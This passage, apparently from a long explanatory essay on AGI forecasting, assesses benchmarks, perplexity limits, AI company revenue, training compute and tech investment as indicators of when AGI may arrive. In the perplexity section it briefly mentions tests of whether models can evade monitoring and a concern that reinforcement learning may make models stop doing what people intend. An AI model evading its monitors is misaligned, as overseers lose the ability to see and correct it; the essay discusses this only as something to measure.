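If a new method brings AGI closer without moving the indicator, the indicator fails the condition, and people who rely on it will miss the change. An indicator that fails the condition can still be useful while developers keep using the same methods.

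The analogy with medical trials is limited because nobody assigns development methods to AI companies at random, as researchers assign treatments to patients. Medical trials also let researchers observe the real outcome, but AGI has never arrived, so researchers can only test one measure of capability against another.

### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

A benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models, can stop being informative long before AGI arrives. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in the general Metaculus question, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Random guessing gives 25%, and a model can't score much above 93% without cheating because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. GPT-4 had already covered 90% of the distance between guessing and that ceiling,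 so later improvements could raise scores only slightly. AI companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when every model passes it. A benchmark has a low value of information both at that point and when every model still fails it, because the next result is almost certain.

GPT-4.1's MMLU score is just above the 90% average that the Metaculus question requires, but people did not conclude from it that AGI had arrived. MMLU passes the first of the five tests, because an AGI could surely do well on it. It fails the second, because a model can do well on it without being able to do most jobs.

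The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to be hard to pass by memorizing. Its visual puzzles require a system to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. Chollet said that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some puzzles that are easy for people. A harder version of the test came out in 2025.

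After results like this, forecasters face an awkward choice between raising their forecast and deciding the test was never a good one. They can reduce the temptation to rationalize by writing down a likelihood ratio before the result comes in.

Combining benchmarks also helps, because harder tests can replace older ones as those become saturated. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this by putting results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The index still depends on people making harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

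### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on exam questions, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

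log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the log score that Metaculus uses for its forecasters, averaged over the tokens and with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a 25% probability would have a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of 1.39. Developers also call the log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because predicting text is what models learn in pretraining, the first stage of their training.

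Pachocki argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that other methods mostly harness it. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

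Pachocki proposed a safety limit, not a way to forecast when AGI will arrive. But if perplexity could show when transformative capabilities were close, it would also be a good indicator of AGI.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

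| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Loss is a poor surrogate for capability by Prentice's last condition. When OpenAI changed its training methods, capability rose by 22 points but loss hardly changed. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A mediocre loss is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off.

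OpenAI's figures over a longer period show the same weakness. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone who relied on perplexity would have seen very little progress in those years, and then a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much improvement in capability perplexity misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, so perplexity doesn't capture the whole effect of newer methods. This gain is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the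 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for proprietary models, especially if a limit on perplexity made companies put more effort into other kinds of training.

### Gaming the number

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Companies want high benchmark scores, so they may train their models on questions similar to those in the benchmarks. That is why the weak Metaculus question restricts the number of SAT exams in the training data. A limit on perplexity would reverse the incentive, because a company could keep developing its models for longer if their perplexity looked worse.

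Kaplan argues that a company could adjust its training to worsen a model's measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its models to predict several tokens at once.

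Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models stop doing what people intend. That shift could weaken the connection between perplexity and AGI even if every company reported its figures honestly. Figures from before anyone proposed a limit are probably more trustworthy, since companies had no such reason to distort them.

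Perplexity also does poorly on the fifth test, because it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well and the sum of −ln pᵢ is 900 for both. If one developer splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. OpenAI also changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which raises doubts about the trend across its own models. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting for the tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text for all companies.

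Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as part of a plan to slow AI development, but they warn that companies could keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. Perplexity would stay flat while the companies built up the ability to improve their models very quickly once the limit was relaxed or someone broke it. A forecaster who took flat perplexity as a sign of slow progress could be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.

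Kaplan suggests tracking three other indicators: a capability score for fully trained models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability score covers reinforcement learning, but companies can still train for the benchmarks behind it. A model's success at evading monitors depends partly on how good the monitors are. Research speed is closer to what might bring AGI about, but outsiders can't check it without access to the companies' internal models. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies to verify such figures.

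## Revenue of AI companies as an indicator

People pay for AI because it is useful to them, so AI companies' revenue is evidence of capabilities that exam scores can miss. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work should also, sooner or later, earn a large share of the world's income. A forecaster can therefore choose a revenue level that would mean AGI and work out when companies will reach it at the present growth rate. If revenue is R₀ now, multiplies by g each year and has to reach R, the wait in years is

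t = ln(R / R₀) / ln(g)

Forecasters nearly always use annualized revenue, also called the run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.

### Three extrapolations

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies until it was about as large as the world economy. The group admitted that the exercise was somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector had leveled off. It still gave the result some weight, because AI could in principle do everything people do.

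Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set a much lower threshold. He assumed that automating all remote work would be worth about $20 trillion a year and that AI companies would keep 10% of it, or $2 trillion. He thought there was about a 30% chance that revenue would keep growing at least exponentially up to that level.

Thomas Larsen's 2026 version uses only Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years. He counts AI as AGI once removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the people would. He expects the leading company's annual revenue to be between $100 billion and $10 trillion at that point. At $10 trillion, one company's revenue would equal about a tenth of the world economy, and the whole AI industry's perhaps half or more, so AGI would probably exist already. Larsen takes the argument seriously but thinks growth will probably slow.

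| | Revenue at the start | Growth per year | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $20 billion | 4.1-fold | $100 trillion | Around the end of 2031 |
| Greenblatt | $20 billion | 3-fold | $2 trillion | Late 2029 |
| Larsen | $10 billion (Anthropic) | 10-fold | $100 billion to $10 trillion | End of 2026 to end of 2028 |

The threshold and the growth rate account for almost all the differences. With Greenblatt's threshold, the AI Futures Project would have got a date in spring 2029. With its own threshold and Greenblatt's growth rate, it would have got autumn 2033.

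The faster revenue grows, the less the choice of threshold affects the forecast date. A threshold ten times higher is reached 3.3 years later if revenue doubles every year, 2.1 years later if it triples and one year later if it grows tenfold. This is why Larsen's thresholds can differ by a factor of 100 and still give dates only two years apart.

The forecast also depends on whose revenue the forecaster extrapolates. On Larsen's trend, Anthropic would earn $10 trillion a year by the end of 2028, while one projection put OpenAI at about $800 billion by then. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) point out that Anthropic grew partly by catching up with and overtaking OpenAI, which it can do only once. They prefer to add the two companies' revenues together.

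### Erdil's longer forecast

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) extrapolated the same kind of trend, using the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, and reached a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to nearly everyone who builds AI.

Erdil derives his threshold from wages. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and jobs that people can do from home make up 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. He lowers this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

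Greenblatt also valued remote work at $20 trillion but required AI companies to earn only a tenth of that. If their revenue triples each year, requiring a tenth instead of the full amount makes the forecast date about two years earlier.

Most of the remaining gap comes from Erdil's view that growth will slow. From early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue grew linearly, by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. He expects growth between linear and exponential, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

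Erdil's precedent is the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after adjusting for inflation. He gives full automation of remote work within ten years a probability of around 30%, because it would happen if AI companies' revenue growth did not slow at all.

### Objections and replies

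You and Bye agree that companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely keep growing by over 100% a year. When they do, a temporary shock may be the reason. The video-call company Zoom and the vaccine maker Moderna both grew very fast during the Covid pandemic, and then their growth collapsed. AI's growth wasn't driven by a pandemic, and its developers keep releasing better products, which most companies don't do after their first success. But You and Bye also note that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and then only threefold in 2024. The growth that coding agents brought in 2026 could slow in the same way.

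Slowdowns in revenue growth are hard to recognize at the time. In early 2026 Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might have started to slow, because its revenue had grown at a rate of sevenfold a year since July 2025, compared with tenfold before. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in three months.

Another objection is that the argument is circular. One critic of Larsen's version compared it to seeing a puppy double in size in a few weeks and concluding that it must be a mutant super-puppy, because if it keeps doubling it will soon be bigger than any dog alive. Larsen's defenders answered that we know puppies stop growing, whereas AI might really be able to take over most of the economy. That is a fair reply to the analogy, but it doesn't remove the circularity. If AI companies can earn $10 trillion only with AGI, the probability that they earn it by some date can't be higher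 than the probability of AGI by that date. So anyone who is confident that the trend will continue to that threshold must already be confident about AGI. In the invented example, where AGI has a 30% probability, it would be inconsistent to give such revenue 40%.

The next few steps of the trend don't have this problem, since revenue could triple from its present level without AGI. A tripling within a year could therefore serve as the indicator event in the invented example.

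Computing capacity may also limit revenue. A reply to Larsen estimated that Anthropic's capacity would only about triple in 2027, and again in 2028. To grow revenue tenfold a year, the company would then have to more than triple what it earns per unit of computing each year. Erdil estimated that, up to April 2025, the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end Nvidia chip (or the equivalent in other chips), with no increase since ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's revenue has since grown ninefold in ten months, so it probably earns more per chip now, unless its capacity grew just as fast or it moved a lot of capacity from research to customers. The leading companies can also grow by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may have so much of the total that their growth will depend on overall chip production, the subject of the next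 section.

High revenue might not require AGI. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year without it, though mostly by selling things that people would otherwise buy elsewhere. AI not much better than today's might earn trillions after spreading through the economy for another decade. You and Bye similarly argue that if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027 and the technology then stopped improving, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Larsen's defenders reply that how quickly revenue grows matters. Businesses need years to reorganize around a new tool, so $10 trillion by 2029 would be hard to explain without AI that can take over people's jobs without such reorganization. Reaching $10 trillion by 2040 would be much weaker evidence of AGI.

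Finally, AGI could arrive before revenue reflects it. A company might use its best system for its own research first, or customers might be slow to adopt it. Competition could also keep prices down. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that if enough companies had similar models, capability could rise very far without revenue rising with it. Low revenue is therefore only weak evidence that AGI is far away. Revenue could also overstate real demand. Another reader suspected that part of the revenue in 2026 came from customers financed by their suppliers.

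### Revenue in the AI Futures Project's model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project started using revenue in its main forecasting model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder would probably come before AGI.

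They first estimate how the leading company's revenue depends on capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than extrapolating revenue directly over time. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. They then guess how much the leading company will be earning when it has an Automated Coder, and the model calculates when AI will reach the capability that corresponds to that revenue.

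Suppose the guess is $1 trillion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, so it would have to grow 12-fold, which corresponds to about 16 more points on the index and takes 13 months. If a chip shortage halved the rise in the index to 7.5 points a year, that growth would take 26 months. A simple extrapolation over time would miss the delay. But the link between revenue and capability may change, for example if companies raise their profit margins or use more of their computers to serve customers. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon, and for the current rate they chose medians of five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's tenfold.

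One of the model's three methods uses revenue. The others use time horizons and the speed-up that programmers get from AI, and the speed-up method has the most weight. The final forecasts also include each forecaster's adjustments.

| Automated Coder | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
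| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found encouraging. The agreement is less reassuring because the same people guessed the inputs for every method, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

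### How $50 billion became $70 billion

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. The following month, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the usual figure was $50 billion. OpenAI had not lost sales, and the higher figure was a recalculation for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

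Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can use gross accounting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI uses net accounting, recording only its own share. If that share were 20%, customers would have to spend $25 billion a year through partners to produce the $20 billion difference, because OpenAI would record only $5 billion. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

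The choice between the two methods hardly affects a long extrapolation. At threefold annual growth, starting from $70 billion instead of $50 billion brings the date forward by less than four months. Mixing the methods is much more misleading. You and Bye estimated OpenAI's revenue at just over $40 billion in August, so anyone comparing that with September's $70 billion would have seen a huge jump and then a collapse in October, neither of which happened.

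Annualizing makes a bigger difference. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12 and adds the two, according to Reuters, quoted in Willison (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites the company's securities filing for the result, $81 billion at the end of October. Dina (2026), citing the FT, reports that Anthropic told investors it had revenue of $16.8 billion from July to September, which is $67 billion annualized. Figures from Sacra imply that it took in only about $35 billion in the 12 months to the end of September. All three annual figures can be correct because the company is growing so fast, but a forecaster has to use the same measure at both ends of a trend.

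### Growth in 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to company statements collected by Willison (2026). It passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). It was $81 billion at the end of October, above the roughly $68 billion projected by Larsen's tenfold trend.

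Most of the gain came early in the year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that growth had slowed in the third quarter and would probably pick up again. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, Ehsan (2026) then described a one-month surge, but also a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply. The third-quarter revenue fits this account, since it allows only a small rise in August and September. Forecasters would have drawn opposite conclusions from September alone and October alone.

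According to the filing, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. This is some evidence that revenue growth came mainly from existing customers rather than new ones. Those customers may have spent more because better models were doing more of their work, or just because more of their staff had started using the same models.

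OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company expected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

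Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about AI as a whole. Customers disliked GPT-6.2 and had good alternatives from Anthropic and Google, so some of their spending probably went to competitors. The two companies' combined revenue still rose from about $105 billion in August to $131 billion at the end of October. This growth, about 2.4-fold a year, was much slower than in the first seven months of 2026 and slower than in 2024 (3.1-fold) or 2025 (4.7-fold).

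### The extrapolation with current figures

Starting from $131 billion at the end of October 2026, the formula gives the following dates. In the last row, revenue starts out growing at threefold a year, but Erdil's 30% slowdown makes each doubling take 1.43 times as long as the one before.

| Growth per year | $2 trillion (Greenblatt) | $20 trillion (Erdil) | $100 trillion (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
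| 4.1-fold | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 |
| 3-fold | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 | Late 2032 |
| 2.4-fold | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2034 |
| 2-fold | Late 2030 | Early 2034 | Mid-2036 |
| 3-fold, then slowing | Mid-2031 | Early 2045 | Late 2070 |

If revenue grows at the rate the AI Futures Project originally used, the project's date comes about six months earlier. Roughly half of that shift is because You and Bye put combined revenue at the start of 2026 at $30 billion instead of $20 billion. The rest is because revenue then grew faster than 4.1-fold a year. If revenue grows at the recent pace of 2.4-fold, Greenblatt's date stays in late 2029.

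The slowdown affects the dates far more than anything that happened in 2026, delaying the lowest threshold by about two years and the highest by 38 years. A forecaster can't tell from past revenue which row to use, because growth that is about to slow looks the same as growth that isn't. For this reason, You and Bye call the extrapolation to the size of the world economy naive and use it mainly to keep count. If revenue tripled every year, it would match the world economy in about six years, so each further year of tripling makes an ordinary slowdown less likely.

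### Bets on AI revenue

In 2023, the superforecasters in the *Conditional Trees* study gave a 33% probability that revenue from deep learning would double every two years before 2030. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has doubled about every six months since the start of 2024. The comparison is rough because the question covers the whole industry, but most of the superforecasters clearly did not expect growth on that scale.

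Anthropic's shares are now a much larger bet on AI revenue than any prediction market. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore, and on 4 December the shares were 45% above their initial price, valuing it at about $2.2 trillion. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth six times its annual revenue in five years. Revenue would then have to grow 48% a year to reach about $580 billion, seven times the October figure. On Larsen's trend, Anthropic would pass that level before the end of 2027.

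The figures of six and 10% are invented, and the calculation ignores any new shares the company issues. The price is also an average over many possible futures, so it could reflect a small chance of several trillion dollars in revenue and a large chance of much less than $580 billion.

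## Training compute, investment and interest rates as indicators

Training compute and investment could give earlier warning of AGI than revenue. Revenue depends on what customers will pay for existing models, whereas companies spend money on chips and training long before a new model earns anything. Interest rates reflect the expectations of a much larger group of people, most of whom have no special interest in AI but still have to guess how well off they will be in 30 years.

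### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. In September 2026 the largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run by September 2026 would have used more than six times as many. Either growth had slowed or companies were revealing too little for outsiders to notice a larger run.

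Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if the company says how many chips it used and for how long. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that training one of its image models took the equivalent of about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this time by the chip's top speed, 125 trillion operations a second, and assumes that the chips ran at 30% of that speed. The result is 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

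If the company reveals the size of the model and of its training text, the usual formula is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

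When a company discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the new model's scores would normally require. Forecasters shouldn't treat this estimate as separate evidence, because it adds no information about the model beyond its scores.

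Epoch AI gives its training compute estimates 90% error margins of a factor of 3, 10 or 31, depending on how much guesswork they involve. At fivefold annual growth, these margins equal about 8, 17 and 26 months of progress. The estimate for GPT-4 is in the least certain group.

### From compute to a date

To convert compute into a date, a forecaster chooses the amount of compute, C, that AGI would require and uses the same formula as for revenue, t = ln(C / C₀) / ln(g). If the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 10²⁹ operations in late 2028. It is hard to know whether AGI needs 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times more, or whether no amount would be enough with current methods.

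Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which had a median of about 2050, used the human brain to estimate how much compute training would need. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Erdil uses, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Grok 4's training took 500 times as many operations, so matching one person's upbringing was not enough to produce AGI. Cotra also considered much higher requirements, since AI needs far more examples than people do to learn the same thing.

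Sarma and colleagues explain that later versions of Cotra's forecast moved the date to around 2030 because algorithmic efficiency and the size of training runs had grown faster than she assumed. Data on these trends show how quickly developers are approaching a given threshold, but not whether the brain is the right basis for estimating that threshold.

Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. While compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold ten times higher delays the date by only 1.4 years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same change would delay it by 5.7 years, and a threshold a thousand times higher would delay it by 17 years.

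Erdil bases a threshold on running AI rather than training it. He argues that computers' speed advantage over people shrinks as tasks become more like ordinary work, from billions of times faster at arithmetic to about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. He therefore expects that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the human workers' brains do. As a rough marker, he uses the point at which the world's AI chips overtake the combined capacity of all human brains, about 10²⁵ operations a second. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy ten times that capacity.

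At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, it would match all human brains in 2034, a decade before Erdil's date. But chip performance per dollar has been improving by only about 30% a year, so annual spending would have to rise from $100 billion in 2024 to about $21 trillion. Better software could reduce that spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Erdil also accepts that AI has advantages over people, such as being able to train one model and run many copies of it.

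### How long the trend can last

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest training runs will reach about 10²⁹ operations by 2030. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that much work. The study examines five possible bottlenecks:

- Investment. The chips for one such cluster would cost about $200 billion.
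- Data. Training runs could use up all public human-written text before 2030, so developers would need more images, video and text written by AI.
- Power. The largest runs would need about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants produce.
- Chip production.
- Latency, the delay in passing data between chips.

Epoch AI concludes that none of these clearly prevents the trend from continuing to 2030, and considers investment the greatest uncertainty.

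The trend can't continue for long after that. In 2025 a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasted. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year and world capacity 2.3-fold, so that share roughly doubles each year. At that rate, one run would need every AI chip in the world by about early 2031. Developers could make the runs longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that runs would reach this length around 2027 if past trends continued.

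Epoch AI did not use the projection to predict when AGI will arrive. It argued that nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, and that AI had made little progress on some important tasks, such as proving substantial new theorems. AI has since proved many of these, which shows that a gap like this can close quickly and that the compute trend gives little warning of it.

### Why compute has become a weaker signal

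In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56. The largest training runs kept growing at that pace, but they did not always produce the best models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

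The main reason was reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for later training. New methods then let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million and leave the rest unchanged. Its total spending would fall by almost 90% with no loss of capability, which could mislead a forecaster who tracked only the total.

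Epoch AI expected compute to start growing quickly again, because developers were expanding the training that follows pretraining so fast that it would soon cost as much as pretraining itself. Training compute leaves out two other ways to improve a model. A company can let the model compute for longer before it answers, or find better algorithms that do more with the same number of operations. Some forecasters account for better algorithms by multiplying raw compute by an estimate of algorithmic progress to get "effective compute". Erdil doubts that one multiplier is enough, because many algorithmic improvements seem to help only very large models.

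It is unclear which compute to count toward a model's training. If a company uses a large model to write training text for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include some or all of the large model's compute. Counting only final training runs would also leave out most research compute. Epoch AI estimates that these runs used roughly 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments.

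A developer's total spending on computing avoids several of these problems because it covers experiments, training and customers' use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. These totals are harder to hide than a single training run, but they can rise because more people are using existing models.

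### What the large technology firms are spending

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI that year at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend a combined total of as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These four and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, The Next Web reported that month in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

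Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the five firms' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's experience that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

### Spending as an implicit forecast

Sarma and colleagues argue that such spending amounts to a forecast, because the firms lose money if AI disappoints. They put it at more than $300 billion a year for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade.

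However, investors may be forecasting high revenue rather than AGI. To recover $740 billion over five years with a 10% annual return, they would need about $195 billion a year after running costs. If the firms spent $740 billion every year for five years, investors would need almost $1 trillion a year. That is far more than AI companies earn now, but only half of the $2 trillion in revenue that Greenblatt used as his threshold for automating remote work.

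Firms that were certain of AGI might spend much more. *AI in 2030* cites an economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work and the best level of investment quickly rises above 10% of the world economy. The four firms plan to spend less than 1%. Chip shortages and cautious lenders could explain part of the difference, so we can't infer from the comparison how likely the firms think AGI is.

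Sarma and colleagues also point out that firms may be spending out of fear. Suppose a firm would lose $3 trillion in value if a rival developed AGI first, and can prevent this by spending $150 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the firm thinks there is more than a 5% chance of AGI. Once one firm starts spending, its rivals have to respond, so if five firms have large budgets, perhaps only one is optimistic about AGI and the other four are afraid of falling behind. The largest firms also have few other attractive uses for so much money.

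The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 primarily drafted Sarma and colleagues' review, while the researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The developers of all three models have a commercial interest in how people judge AI forecasts and spending. The researchers say they found no consistent bias in the drafts' errors, but they could not rule out shared blind spots among the models.

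### Forecasts that influence what they predict

The companies that invest most in AI often publish the earliest forecasts of AGI. These forecasts help them raise money, and forecasters then cite the spending as a sign that AGI is near. Someone who treats a company's forecast and its budget as separate evidence may be counting the same belief twice. If each alone would justify a likelihood ratio of 2, treating them as independent would raise a forecast from 30% to 63%. If the budget merely follows from the forecast, the correct figure is 46%.

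A forecast can also change the date of AGI itself. Suppose the probability of AGI by some date would be 24% if nobody expected it, and rises by two percentage points for every ten points in the published forecast, because investors respond by paying for more chips. With f for the published forecast, the probability is

P = 0.24 + 0.2f

Publishing 24% would raise the probability to 28.8%, so the forecast would be too low as soon as it came out. Only a forecast of 30% would remain correct after publication.

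Forecasts can also delay AGI, for example by persuading governments to restrict training. If the probability were 36% without any forecast and fell by two percentage points for every ten points in the published forecast, the forecast that stays correct after publication would again be 30%. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the number alone whether publishing it speeds up or slows down AGI.

The problem is worse if people react strongly. With P = 0.03 + 0.9f, the consistent forecast is 30%, but changing 0.03 to 0.04 raises it to 40%. A small disagreement about the technology then leads to a large disagreement about the forecast. Nobody has measured how strongly AI investment responds to AGI forecasts, so these effect sizes are invented.

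### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

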